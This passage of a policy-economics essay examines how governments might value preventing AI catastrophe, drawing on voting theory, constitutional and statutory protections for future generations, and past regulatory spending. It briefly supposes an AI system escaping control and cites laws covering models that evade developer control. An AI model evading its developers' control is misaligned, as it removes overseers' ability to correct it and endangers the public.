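| Also half of the other's benefit and cost | $180 | $210 | Reject |

The middle row is a mistake. If Ana is glad when Ben gains $60, she should also be sorry when he loses $70. Counting both feelings increases benefits and costs in the same proportion, so the answer is the same as when neither is counted.

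Shulman and Thornley accept this but say it doesn't apply to refuges, because future generations benefit without paying. That is true if the government pays for the refuges out of current taxes. If it borrows the money, later generations will repay some of it, and people who care about those generations should care about that cost too.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the vote that failed. Each voter counted the dollars her neighbours would lose, but not their wish to help the future. By their own values, each neighbour would lose 1 and gain 400. If she counted everything her neighbours care about, she would vote for the law no matter how much weight she gave them. She would vote against it only if she cared about their money and ignored their ideals.

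A ministry can also accidentally count concern for later generations twice. People who say what they would pay to prevent an AI catastrophe may already be thinking of their grandchildren, so the ministry shouldn't add another $5 for later generations. Asking separately about something like a refuge would help avoid double-counting.

### From a vote to a preference

Even if people vote partly out of concern for the future, it is hard to infer from the laws they get what they wanted.

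Shulman and Thornley observe that politicians and regulators lack incentives to promote measures whose benefits arrive after they have left office. If a government elected in 2028 raises taxes to prevent a catastrophe in 2040, voters will notice the tax at once but may never notice the benefit, because the catastrophe won't happen. The absence of a law is therefore weak evidence that citizens wouldn't pay for one.

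*A Biological Theory of Social Discounting* (2014) offers a more optimistic model, in which people choose more patiently together than alone and require private investments to earn at least 2 to 3 percentage points more than public ones. But this result follows from assuming that natural selection acts on individuals for private saving and on groups for public saving. Elections might well produce less patience than the model predicts.

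Voters may also support a law that helps later generations without caring about them. The economist Antonio Rangel modelled societies that invest in education and the environment, which benefit the young, and pay pensions, which benefit the old. In his model, a society of selfish people invests too little in the young without pensions, but can invest the right amount with them. People who expect the young to pay their pensions only in return for schooling will vote for schools out of self-interest. A ministry that took the school budget as evidence of altruism would therefore overestimate how much these voters would pay to protect people born after their deaths.

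People not yet born cannot vote. Marglin thought this was right, since a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present citizens. An earlier economist, A. C. Pigou, called government the "trustee for unborn generations" and thought it should protect them from our preference for ourselves. Broome sides with Pigou on how to evaluate a project. He thinks an evaluation should find out what would be best, taking into account the wellbeing of future people. He leaves open whether a government may then override its voters. In the isolation example, future people gain $2 for every dollar the living give up, but the living value that gain at only 40 cents. A ministry estimating society's willingness to pay should use the 40 cents, as long as it doesn't treat this as what the $2 is worth to the people who receive it.

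Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on a refuge that would cost each of them $10. If 400 would pay $50 and 600 would pay $5, the refuge is worth $23,000 to them and costs $10,000, but it loses by 600 votes to 400. If instead 600 would pay $12 and 400 would pay nothing, the refuge is worth only $7,200, but it wins.

With three or more options, there may be no consistent majority view. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must choose between AI safety, pandemic defences and a tax cut.

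| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | AI safety | Pandemic defences | Tax cut |
| Ben | Pandemic defences | Tax cut | AI safety |
| Chloe | Tax cut | AI safety | Pandemic defences |

AI safety beats pandemic defences by two votes to one, pandemic defences beat the tax cut, and the tax cut beats AI safety. If parliament first compares AI safety with pandemic defences and then puts the winner against the tax cut, the tax cut wins. If it starts by comparing pandemic defences with the tax cut, AI safety wins. The resulting law therefore depends as much on who set the agenda as on what people wanted.

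The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting system can't fully prevent inconsistent collective rankings. If a system respects unanimous preferences, lets no single voter dictate the result, and ranks any two options only by how voters rank those two, it will fail to rank three or more options consistently for some combinations of voters' preferences. Broome concludes from Arrow's theorem and later ones that a government that only carries out the electorate's wishes can't be pursuing a coherent goal.

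Arrow's problem does not arise in a vote on the size of one budget if each voter has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative, so the majority view is consistent, though it still ignores how strongly people feel. Adding up willingness to pay also avoids the problem, because it uses amounts as well as rankings, but it gives more influence to people who have more money.

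### What present citizens will accept

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It could pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. They argue that the government would lose the support of most of its citizens, so no democratic government could adopt and sustain such a policy.

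They therefore propose that the government fund whatever passes a cost-benefit test based on the interests of the living, plus whatever citizens would pay for out of moral commitment, and nothing more. People who want to spend more may try to persuade other citizens, but they shouldn't press the government to go further than those citizens would pay for. One reason is respect for what other people want. Another is that voters who suspect these advocates of wanting to sacrifice the present may refuse to work with them, even on measures that would benefit everyone.

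A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still lose a vote. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to accept such policies, because a policy based on citizens' willingness to pay tends not to cost them much more than it is in their interest to pay. But this is true only on average, and an equal fee can lose a vote even when average willingness to pay is high, as the climate poll suggested. Charging people different amounts can sometimes help. The refuge that lost by 600 votes to 400 would pass unanimously if the 400 citizens who want it most paid $20 each and the rest paid about $3.33, although a government can't easily tell who those 400 are.

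The policies voters will accept can also change. Shulman and Thornley note that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major moral priority in about six decades, and they hope that concern for the long-term future will do the same. A ministry that measured altruistic willingness to pay in 2026 would therefore have to measure it again later. It should also leave persuading the public to others, because it could otherwise use advertising to increase its own budget.

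A policy that survives several elections is better evidence than a single vote, because successive governments have had the chance to repeal it. Still, its survival shows only that voters tolerated the cost, and they might have tolerated twice as much.

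## What have democracies promised to future generations?

A ministry that can't measure altruistic willingness to pay directly could look at what elected governments have already promised. A democratic commitment is a constitution, statute, treaty, adopted target or standing budget decision by which an elected government binds itself to protect someone or something. Many explicitly mention future generations. Some are far more binding than others, and a promise that nobody can enforce is weak evidence that anyone would pay to keep it.

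### Constitutions

Araujo and Koessler (2021), in *The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations*, examined every past and present national constitution. As of 2021, 81 of 196 countries' constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations, according to their Verfassungsblog summary (2022). The trend began in the early 1990s. Older references were mostly in preambles, next to words such as liberty and justice. Newer clauses more often impose duties on the state and mainly concern the environment, natural resources, public finances or a society's values.

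The count overstates how much voters have agreed to, because many of the 196 countries aren't democracies. Araujo and Koessler also think that African and formerly communist countries used these clauses partly to signal commitment to the international community. The International Monetary Fund, for example, urged Niger to create a constitutional fund for future generations. If lenders asked for a clause, we can't infer from it what citizens would pay.

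Enforcement is rare too. By 2022 no court had enforced a right that belonged to future generations themselves. Norway's Supreme Court held that the country's environmental clause, which mentions future generations, has legal content, but the court set a "very high" threshold for enforcing the clause. Hungary's ombudsman for future generations can investigate and join lawsuits, but the office is weaker than the one it replaced.

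*Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"* argues that constitutions don't need to give rights to people who don't exist yet, because the state's existing constitutional duties can protect future conditions. The best test of this argument so far is in Germany.

### The German climate ruling

Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, obliges the state to protect the "natural foundations of life", partly for the sake of future generations. A 2019 climate act required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, with yearly limits until then. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits once, in 2025. Young Germans, two environmental associations and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal challenged the act as too weak.

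The judges agreed with part of the challenge. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) reasons roughly as follows:

1. The constitution obliges Germany to help stop global warming, and parliament had defined the goal as keeping it well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. Carbon dioxide is practically impossible to remove from the atmosphere at present, so Germany can emit only a limited further amount. A government advisory council had put this at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, for a limit of 1.75°C.
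3. The act allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030, of which a little over 6 billion would be carbon dioxide.
4. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes, barely enough for one more year at the emissions expected in 2031.
5. The state might then have to restrict almost everything people do, since nearly all activities cause emissions.

The 2019 act had already made the post-2030 restrictions likely, which the judges called an "advance interference-like effect" on people's freedom. The young Germans could sue at once because nobody could take the emissions back, so by the time the restrictions arrived it could be too late to complain. The court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that one generation may not use up most of the allowed emissions while making little of the effort to reduce them,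 if this leaves later generations with drastic cuts.

The court ordered less than this principle might suggest. It told parliament only to set out, by the end of 2022, how emissions targets would continue to fall after 2030. It didn't find the 55% target too low, because the 6.7-billion-tonne figure was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit. The global estimate behind that figure could be wrong by 400 billion tonnes in either direction. Germany's share of that error, based on its 1.1% of the world's population, is 4.4 billion tonnes, or about two-thirds of the country's allowance.

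Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65%, added a target of 88% for 2040 and moved the deadline for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court hadn't ordered any spending, but in March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to allow €500 billion of borrowing for infrastructure and climate neutrality. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the ruling. The same amendment loosened Germany's limit on public debt, a limit that supporters had defended as protecting later taxpayers. Future Germans will therefore both benefit from the investments and repay some of the loans.

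### Who can use the German argument?

The successful complainants in this case were all living people. The judges held that the state has a duty to protect unborn generations, but that these generations "do not yet carry any fundamental rights", so nobody can sue on their behalf. The environmental associations couldn't sue as "advocates of nature" either. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal lost because future German restrictions wouldn't apply to them, and because the court found no breach of any duty Germany might have to protect them from climate change.

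The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Future Rights of Present Generations* describes a wider move toward relying on the future rights of people who are already alive. Lawyers began to discuss the rights of future generations in the 1970s, when environmental harm seemed distant. Now that it is much closer, they can base their arguments on the future rights of living people. The same approach would suit a catastrophe that might come in 2035, since most of its victims would be people alive today.

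Suppose a government spends nothing on controlling AI until 2035, and then has to shut down every large data centre within a week because a system has escaped control. By then hospitals, banks and factories depend on AI, so the shutdown restricts almost everyone's freedom. A lawyer could argue today that the government's neglect is already making that restriction likely. But unlike the climate complainants, she would have no legal goal like the temperature limit to cite, and no measurable allowance that shrinks with each year of neglect.

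Article 20a would probably not help her, because it concerns nature and animals. The constitution separately obliges the state to protect life, which could include protecting people from a deadly technology. But courts apply this duty leniently. A government breaches it by doing nothing, or by taking measures that are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of the goal. A country with a small AI safety institute might well meet that standard.

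She would also need convincing evidence. In environmental matters, the court requires parliament to consider even "mere indications" of serious or irreversible harm, as long as they are reliable enough. The judges trusted the climate estimates because many scientists had checked them in a formal process. Surveys in which AI researchers' answers shift with the wording would meet this standard less easily.

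### Montana and other courts

Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law about the environmental reviews that officials carry out before approving projects. The law barred reviewers from considering "actual or potential impacts beyond Montana's borders", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Other Notable Climate Change Litigation Developments* (2025). The Montana Supreme Court (2024) struck down the restriction, holding that the constitutional right includes a stable climate system. The Network for Public Health Law notes that the court relied on earlier case law describing the right as "forward-looking and preventative".

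The ruling lets officials consider greenhouse gas emissions again, but it doesn't cap emissions or commit any money. As in Germany, the winning plaintiffs were living people, who had to show "a sufficient personal stake". Delegates wrote the right in 1972, and judges extended it to the climate half a century later. Eggert reports in *Montana Supreme Court sides with youth plaintiffs in landmark climate lawsuit* that the governor and Republican legislators accused the justices of exceeding their authority. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it makes the ruling harder to use as evidence of what voters want.

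Courts elsewhere are moving the same way. *The Protection of Future Generations in Digital Constitutionalism* (2025) cites the German ruling and a 2025 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights as proof that justice between generations is now part of fundamental rights. An advisory opinion guides states on the law but does not set their budgets.

### A statute with little money

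Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, councils, health boards and other public bodies must seek to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". They must set objectives and take "all reasonable steps" to meet them. A commissioner advises them and can review what they do.

In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, examined how well this works. It quoted an economist who pointed out that the commissioner's office gets £1.6 million a year to guide almost £30 billion of public spending, or about £1 for every £19,000. This ratio does not measure the value Wales places on later generations, because the act is supposed to change how public bodies spend the £30 billion. Redirecting even 1% of that money would shift about £300 million, but nobody knows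 how much the act has redirected. Several witnesses said it was difficult to trace any particular decision to the act, and the Auditor General thought that assessing its value for money might be impossible.

The act is also hard to enforce. According to several organisations that gave evidence, nobody has successfully used it to challenge a public body's decision. After a formal review, public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but don't have to follow them. Commissioners have carried out only two such reviews, and new accounting rules prevent the office from saving money for more. The Welsh Government also rejected proposals to ring-fence money for preventing problems, because it wanted public bodies to control their own budgets.

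In March 2026 the committee recommended strengthening the act, including by considering whether to let the commissioner take public bodies to court. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports some progress. For example, all 13 local public services boards are working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report. The commissioner planned to ask the new Welsh Government for an updated response to that report by 1 November 2026.

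The Welsh act may have lasted for over ten years only because it is weak and requires so little of voters. Israel, by contrast, gave its own commissioner for future generations the power to delay legislation, and then abolished the post after a single term.

### Declarations

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the declaration, governments pledged to take the needs and interests of later generations into account. It isn't legally binding and doesn't commit any funding.

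The EU and its member states endorsed the declaration. In March 2026 the European Commission followed up with its *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), which plans an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in early 2028. On AI, the Commission will ask an ethics group for advice on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods".

The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) points out that the EU's strategy creates no legal obligations, though such documents often lead to legislation. It also criticises the Commission for not adopting a citizens' panel's proposal for an independent council on fairness between generations. Perhaps citizens who have studied the subject want more protection than officials are willing to offer. But the panel members did not have to pay for the council they recommended,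 so their proposal has the same weakness as an opinion poll.

### Would these promises cover extinction?

Most of these promises concern the environment or public finances, so a court that kept to their wording wouldn't apply them to AI. The Welsh act might be broad enough to cover AI, but lawyers would still have to settle whom it protects if humanity could die out.

On a narrow reading, a promise to future generations protects only the people who will live. The Welsh wording fits this reading well, because if nobody is alive after 2035, nobody will be unable to meet their needs then. Similarly, someone who sets up a trust to pay for her grandchildren's schooling doesn't oblige her children to have children. The German judges also seem to have assumed that there would be later generations, since they wrote about how much those generations would have to give up.

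A broader reading includes an interest in humanity's continued existence. It would be odd for a law to forbid us to poison the rivers that people will use in 2100 but allow us to cause human extinction before then. Porter and Gibbons's *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* supports this reading, starting from the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just society follows the principles its members would want all earlier generations to have followed. Presumably, no generation would want its predecessors to have risked its existence.

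Only a generation that exists can want anything. If extinction prevents a generation from existing, nobody is left to object to the principles its predecessors followed, so the argument may assume what it needs to prove. Porter and Gibbons also doubt that democracies handle such risks well, partly because voters know little about them. Porter and Gibbons would probably not accept existing laws as a measure of how much protection later generations should get, given that doubt.

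The two readings disagree about only one of these groups:

| People affected | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A child born in 2030 who dies in a catastrophe in 2035 | Protected | Protected |
| People born in 2050 after AI has permanently disempowered humanity | Protected | Protected |
| People who would have been born in 2050 if humanity had survived | Not protected | Protected |

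Even on the narrow reading, a ministry can count everyone the catastrophe would kill. This reading is probably closer to what legislators had in mind, because they were thinking about pollution and debt. But they may have left out survival only because it seemed too obvious to mention. Courts haven't settled the matter. Nolan argues in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts* that unclear definitions have hampered even ordinary environmental cases about children and future generations.

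### Laws that name catastrophic AI risk

Laws about advanced AI address the danger more directly. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include a model helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. These duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

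California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic under this law if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

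New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. They planned for the act to take effect in January 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's definition may not reveal how much legislators value a life. Dividing $1 billion by 50 victims gives $20 million per victim, not far above the official $14.2 million, but legislators may simply have picked round numbers. The definition also determines only which risks a company must plan for, and the company decides how much to spend on them. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would have 100 million times as many victims as the smallest one the definition covers, but the law doesn't require proportionally more effort to prevent it.

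These laws mainly bind developers and don't set a public budget for AI safety, but complying with them costs money. Suppose ten developers each spend $20 million a year complying with such a law. The legislature has then committed $200 million a year to safety, and customers will pay part of it through higher prices. If legislators knew the cost when they voted, they presumably thought the protection was worth at least that much.

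### What a ministry can take from a promise

Some legal texts could help a ministry rank programmes. The German court held that climate protection doesn't automatically override other goals but gains weight as warming gets worse, and that irreversible harm needs an especially good justification. Suppose two programmes cost $5 billion each and would each prevent 1,000 expected deaths, one by reducing floods and the other by making an irreversible AI catastrophe less likely. A ministry bound by a similar principle for AI would have a reason to fund the AI programme first. If the AI programme cost $6 billion, the principle alone wouldn't determine which to fund first.

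A legal duty can also set a minimum. A government that must protect life and has reliable indications of a serious danger can't choose to do nothing. A ministry deciding between AI safety budgets of zero, $1 billion and $10 billion would therefore have to rule out zero. Judges would probably let parliament choose between the other two, much as the German court let the 2030 emissions target stand.

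A legal text usually needs to contain a number, such as an emissions limit, for a ministry to infer from it what society would pay. Analysts can then estimate the cost of meeting that number. No legislature appears to have set a maximum acceptable probability of AI catastrophe.

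## What do governments' past spending decisions reveal?

Analysts can infer how much a government values a life, or a unit of risk, from the safety programmes it accepts and rejects. This implied value is the value that would make a past decision worthwhile. Suppose a transport ministry spends $30 million on crash barriers that its engineers expect to prevent 10 deaths. It pays $3 million per death prevented, so it presumably values a life at $3 million or more. If it also rejects a $40 million lighting scheme that would prevent 5 deaths, or $8 million per death prevented, it presumably values a life at less than $8 million.

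Without the rejected scheme, we would know only the minimum the ministry would pay to prevent a death. A ministry that had considered only the barriers might be willing to pay $50 million per death prevented.

### Working backwards from an agency's choices

Officials also care about noise, jobs and votes, so their decisions rarely split cleanly at a single cutoff. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (McFadden, 1975) developed a statistical method for such cases. The analyst lists the options an agency had and looks for the weights on costs and benefits that best predict its choices. The agency behaves as if it were applying those weights, even if no official wrote them down.

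McFadden (1976) applied the method to the freeway routes that California's Division of Highways selected. Suppose the division would usually pay an extra $2 million for a route that spared ten homes, but usually refuse to pay $4 million. Those choices would imply that it valued sparing a home at between $200,000 and $400,000.

McFadden also tested for political influence, which can distort the values inferred from spending decisions. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared California's planned high-speed rail network with alternative designs and inferred that the planners gave a lot of weight to political support. An analyst who ignored this might mistake a detour through politically friendly districts for evidence that the planners placed a high value on saving travel time there.

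### What US regulators would pay to prevent a cancer

Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, studied how the EPA decided which asbestos products to ban. The agency considered 39 products, and for 31 of them it estimated both the cost of a ban and the number of cancers a ban would prevent. These are some of its decisions, in 1989 dollars:

| Product | Cancers prevented | Cost per cancer prevented | Banned? |
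|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement drum brake linings | 136 | $0.1 million | Yes |
| Clutch facings | 0.54 | $20 million | Yes |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | 0.41 | $77 million | Yes |
| Automatic transmission parts | 0.0004 | $500 million | Yes |
| Asbestos packing | 0.01 | $43 million | No |
| Reinforced plastics | 0.66 | $62 million | No |
| Missile liners | 0.32 | $3.2 billion | No |

No single cut-off fits all of these decisions, so Van Houtven and Cropper estimated an equation for the probability of a ban:

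score = 0.31 + 4.85 × (cancers prevented) − 0.099 × (cost in millions of dollars).

A higher score means a ban is more likely. Preventing one more cancer raises the score by 4.85, and each extra $1 million of cost lowers it by 0.099. The implied value of preventing one cancer is therefore about $49 million (4.85 ÷ 0.099 ≈ 49), roughly ten times the estimates from wage studies at the time.

The EPA's transmission-parts ban shows why it is better to use the whole pattern of decisions than the one with the highest cost per cancer avoided. $500 million per cancer looks outrageous, but the ban cost only about $200,000 in total, so the EPA had little reason to think hard about it.

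The $49 million also depends on the EPA's assumptions that the substitutes for asbestos were harmless and that a cancer decades away should count as much as an immediate one. If all the cancers came ten years later and the EPA had discounted them at 3% a year, the implied value would be $65 million. A federal appeals court overturned the ban, partly because the EPA had ignored the timing of the cancers and the risks of the substitutes, and partly because the court judged the costs too high for the benefits. It isn't obvious whether the agency or the court was closer to what Americans wanted.

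Beliefs may matter even more for pesticides. In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) analysed 242 decisions about whether farmers could keep using a cancer-causing pesticide on a particular crop. The decisions implied a value of $35 million for preventing a cancer in someone who applied the pesticide, but only $60,000 for preventing one in someone who ate the treated food.

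Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about applicators because they were easier to identify and each faced a much larger risk. Officials may also have disbelieved the estimates for food, which assumed that residues stayed at the legal maximum. On that assumption, the EPA attributed 200 cancers a year to macadamia nuts treated with a single fungicide. If officials thought the true number of cancers from food was a hundredth of the official estimate, their decisions would imply $6 million per cancer instead of $60,000.

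Interest groups influenced these decisions too. The EPA was more likely to ban a pesticide if environmental groups had commented on the proposal and less likely if growers had.

The law can also change the implied value. Van Houtven and Cropper examined limits on toxic air pollutants such as benzene and arsenic. Until 1987, the EPA's choices implied a value of about $16 million per cancer case avoided. That year a court ruled that the agency had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before it could consider costs, and its later choices implied $194 million. A change in how much Americans valued life surely doesn't explain this twelvefold increase.

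If a ministry used these values for an AI safety programme that would prevent 1,000 expected deaths, it could justify almost any budget:

| Decisions | Implied value per cancer | Justified spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, people who eat the food | $60,000 | $60 million |
| Air pollutants before the 1987 ruling | $16 million | $16 billion |
| Pesticides, applicators | $35 million | $35 billion |
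| Asbestos | $49 million | $49 billion |
| Air pollutants after the ruling | $194 million | $194 billion |

(The pesticide values are in 1986 dollars and the others in 1989 dollars.)

The spread is just as wide outside environmental policy. In 1995 Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 life-saving measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. Their list includes measures that nobody adopted, so these figures are what the measures cost, not necessarily what society was willing to pay for them.

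### Foreign aid and the value of strangers

All of these rules protected the regulator's own citizens. Foreign aid gives some evidence of how much people will pay to help strangers, and an extension of Jones's model uses it to estimate how altruistic people are. In this model, people divide their income among consumption, foreign aid and AI safety.

1. A country that gives up consumption to save lives abroad must place some value on a stranger's life, and the size of its aid budget indicates how much.
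2. A lower risk of extinction protects about 8 billion people at once.
3. If people care about those 8 billion as much as they care about the people aid saves, AI safety is worth more to them. The best amount to spend rises from Jones's rough 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

If the 4% has the same unit mismatch as Jones's 1.8%, the corrected figures are about 0.4% and 0.18% of GDP a year. The altruistic part is still slightly larger than the selfish part.

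Aid budgets have since fallen sharply. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) that its main donors gave 0.26% of their national income in 2025, down from 0.34% in 2024. After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, their aid fell by 23.1%, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and the United Kingdom by 10.8%.

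Suppose the 4% corresponds to aid before the cuts, and the altruistic 2.2 points rise and fall in proportion to the aid budget. The new results, in the model's original units, would be:

| Aid budget | Change in 2025 | Best AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| All main donors | −23.1% | 3.5% |
| United States | −56.9% | 2.7% |
| United Kingdom | −10.8% | 3.8% |
| Hungary | +45.7% | 5.0% |

These changes in aid are much more likely to reflect new government priorities than a change in how much people care about strangers. Taken literally, they would mean that Americans cared less than half as much about strangers in 2025 as in 2024, while Hungarians cared almost 50% more. SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) describes one such shift in priorities, from aid to defence. A government that makes this shift may value strangers as much as before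 but worry more about war.

Much of the aid budget isn't meant to save strangers' lives. In 2025 donors spent $23 billion of their $174 billion on refugees in their own countries. If aid from EU institutions is included, Ukraine received more than all of sub-Saharan Africa, and donors clearly had strategic reasons for that. Health aid is a better guide, but it has fallen too. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* forecasts a drop of as much as 63% from its 2022 peak.

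The extension focuses on aid programmes that survived the cuts. This makes the estimate steadier, but it would hide a real decline in altruism, because the programmes voters no longer wanted to fund would be missing from the data.

An average over ten years would be better than a single budget or only the spending that has survived. Total aid rose by 32.7% between 2019 and 2023, but by 2025 it was 4.2% below its 2019 level. An analyst who used 2023 would therefore estimate the altruistic part to be almost 40% larger than one who used 2025, while 2019 and 2025 would give nearly the same answer. *Aid is shrinking* (Otterstedt and De Fraia, 2026) cites a projected further fall of 6.9% in 2026. If aid stays low through several elections, there will be a stronger case that voters care less.

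### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear waste

Like an AI catastrophe, an asteroid strike could kill almost everyone, and a country that prevents one protects all the others for free. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates the value of a life implied by American spending on asteroid defence.

1. Each year there is about a 1 in 700,000 chance of an asteroid that might end civilisation, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that could destroy a city. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so its yearly risk from both is about 2.4 in a million.
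2. Suppose NASA's work has halved that risk. Over ten years, this lowers the probability of disaster by 12 in a million.
3. With 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,100 expected deaths.
4. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per death.

Chevalier compares this with the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses for the same ten-year period. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the calculation treats an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed the whole population. Leaving out city-destroying asteroids raises the cost to about $1.2 million per death.

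The $0.75 million is also only a minimum unless the government could have bought more protection at the same price. Chevalier assumes that it could, but acknowledges that further spending might achieve less. If the next telescope would cost $20 million per death prevented, a government that used the full official value of a life could still decide not to build it.

A lack of public support doesn't explain the low spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults called it a top priority for NASA and only 9% said the agency shouldn't do it. In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to find most of the large asteroids near the Earth, but it provided little money at first, and serious work on deflecting them began only in 2015.

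In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never provided most of the money. Suppose there was a 20% chance that another pandemic would kill 1.2 million Americans in that period, and the plan would have cut the chance to 15%. It would then have prevented 60,000 expected deaths at about $1.1 million each. If members of Congress believed those numbers, they implicitly valued a life at less than $1.1 million. But they may have doubted that the plan would work, or been tired of spending on pandemics after Covid.

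Governments have been more generous with nuclear waste, which will remain dangerous long after everyone now alive has died. From 1983 to 2014, American electricity customers paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear power towards a permanent disposal site. If such a site cost $100 billion and prevented 1,000 deaths over 10,000 years, it would cost $100 million per death prevented, before discounting, and nearly all the people it saved would be people not yet born.

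The fee might reflect great concern for later generations, but people living near the waste also feared for themselves, and customers paid the fee as a small addition to a bill they had to pay anyway. The country still has no permanent site for this waste, so the money collected shows what people tolerated paying rather than how much protection they received.

### What governments spend on AI safety

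Published figures for AI safety spending are rough. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) assumes that all the world's government AI safety institutes together spend $100 million a year. Fox adds an estimated $176 million for companies, charities and universities, plus a generous margin of error, and concludes that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment research, or under 0.0004% of its GDP. Fox argues for a much larger government fund, which could be a reason to understate current spending, but the margin of error raises the estimate.

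Government budgets for AI safety are hard to compare. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Canada promised its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The EU's AI Office studies risks, but it also enforces the AI Act and promotes European AI, so its total budget would overstate its spending on safety. Estimates that define safety spending more broadly can put the American total at $1 billion to $2 billion a year, most of it outside CAISI.

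The United States spent about $300 million on asteroid defence in 2025, three times Fox's figure for all the institutes. Chevalier notes that Congress and the president kept up asteroid spending in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, it is over 400 times the American asteroid risk. Spending as much on AI relative to the risk as on asteroids would mean $125 billion a year. That would make sense only if money reduced both risks equally well, and it probably doesn't. NASA has pushed an asteroid off its path in a test, whereas nobody has shown how to control an AI system much more capable than its makers.

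### Does a small budget show that people care little?

A finance official could argue that if citizens really cared about an AI catastrophe, governments would already be spending more to prevent one. Others conclude from the same budgets that governments are spending too little. Lee, in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, compares about $0.1 billion of American spending on AI safety with $800 billion on the military, and calls the gap a massive inconsistency between belief and behaviour. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates that a planner facing even a 1% risk should give up at least 10% of consumption each year, and calls the underinvestment "colossal". The official could reply that voters evidently don't share the planner's values.

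Suppose Britain spends £100 million on a programme that lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 68 million people in the country by 0.01 percentage points. The programme prevents 68 million × 0.0001 = 6,800 expected deaths, at about £14,700 each. British officials normally value preventing a death at around £2 million. At first sight, the government seems to place less than a hundredth as much value on preventing a death from AI as on preventing one on the road.

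But this assumes that ministers believed the programme would achieve the 0.01-point reduction. If they valued each life at £2 million and thought the programme was only just worthwhile, they must have expected it to prevent £100 million ÷ £2 million = 50 deaths, a reduction of about 0.00007 percentage points.

The programme costs £1.47 per person, so any combination of belief and concern that satisfies

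value of a life × believed reduction in risk = £1.47

fits the budget equally well:

| Believed reduction in risk | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|
| 0.01 points | £14,700 |
| 0.001 points | £147,000 |
| 0.0001 points | £1.47 million |
| 0.00007 points | about £2 million |

Ministers' belief that the risk is low would be a good reason for a small budget if it came from careful study. But they could also believe this because they have never looked at the evidence, and then we could infer very little from the budget about what they would choose if they had. Chevalier points out that the public would struggle to judge whether spending on AI risk is adequate, because the probability is so uncertain. Voters who don't know whether £100 million is the right amount will put little pressure on ministers to spend more.

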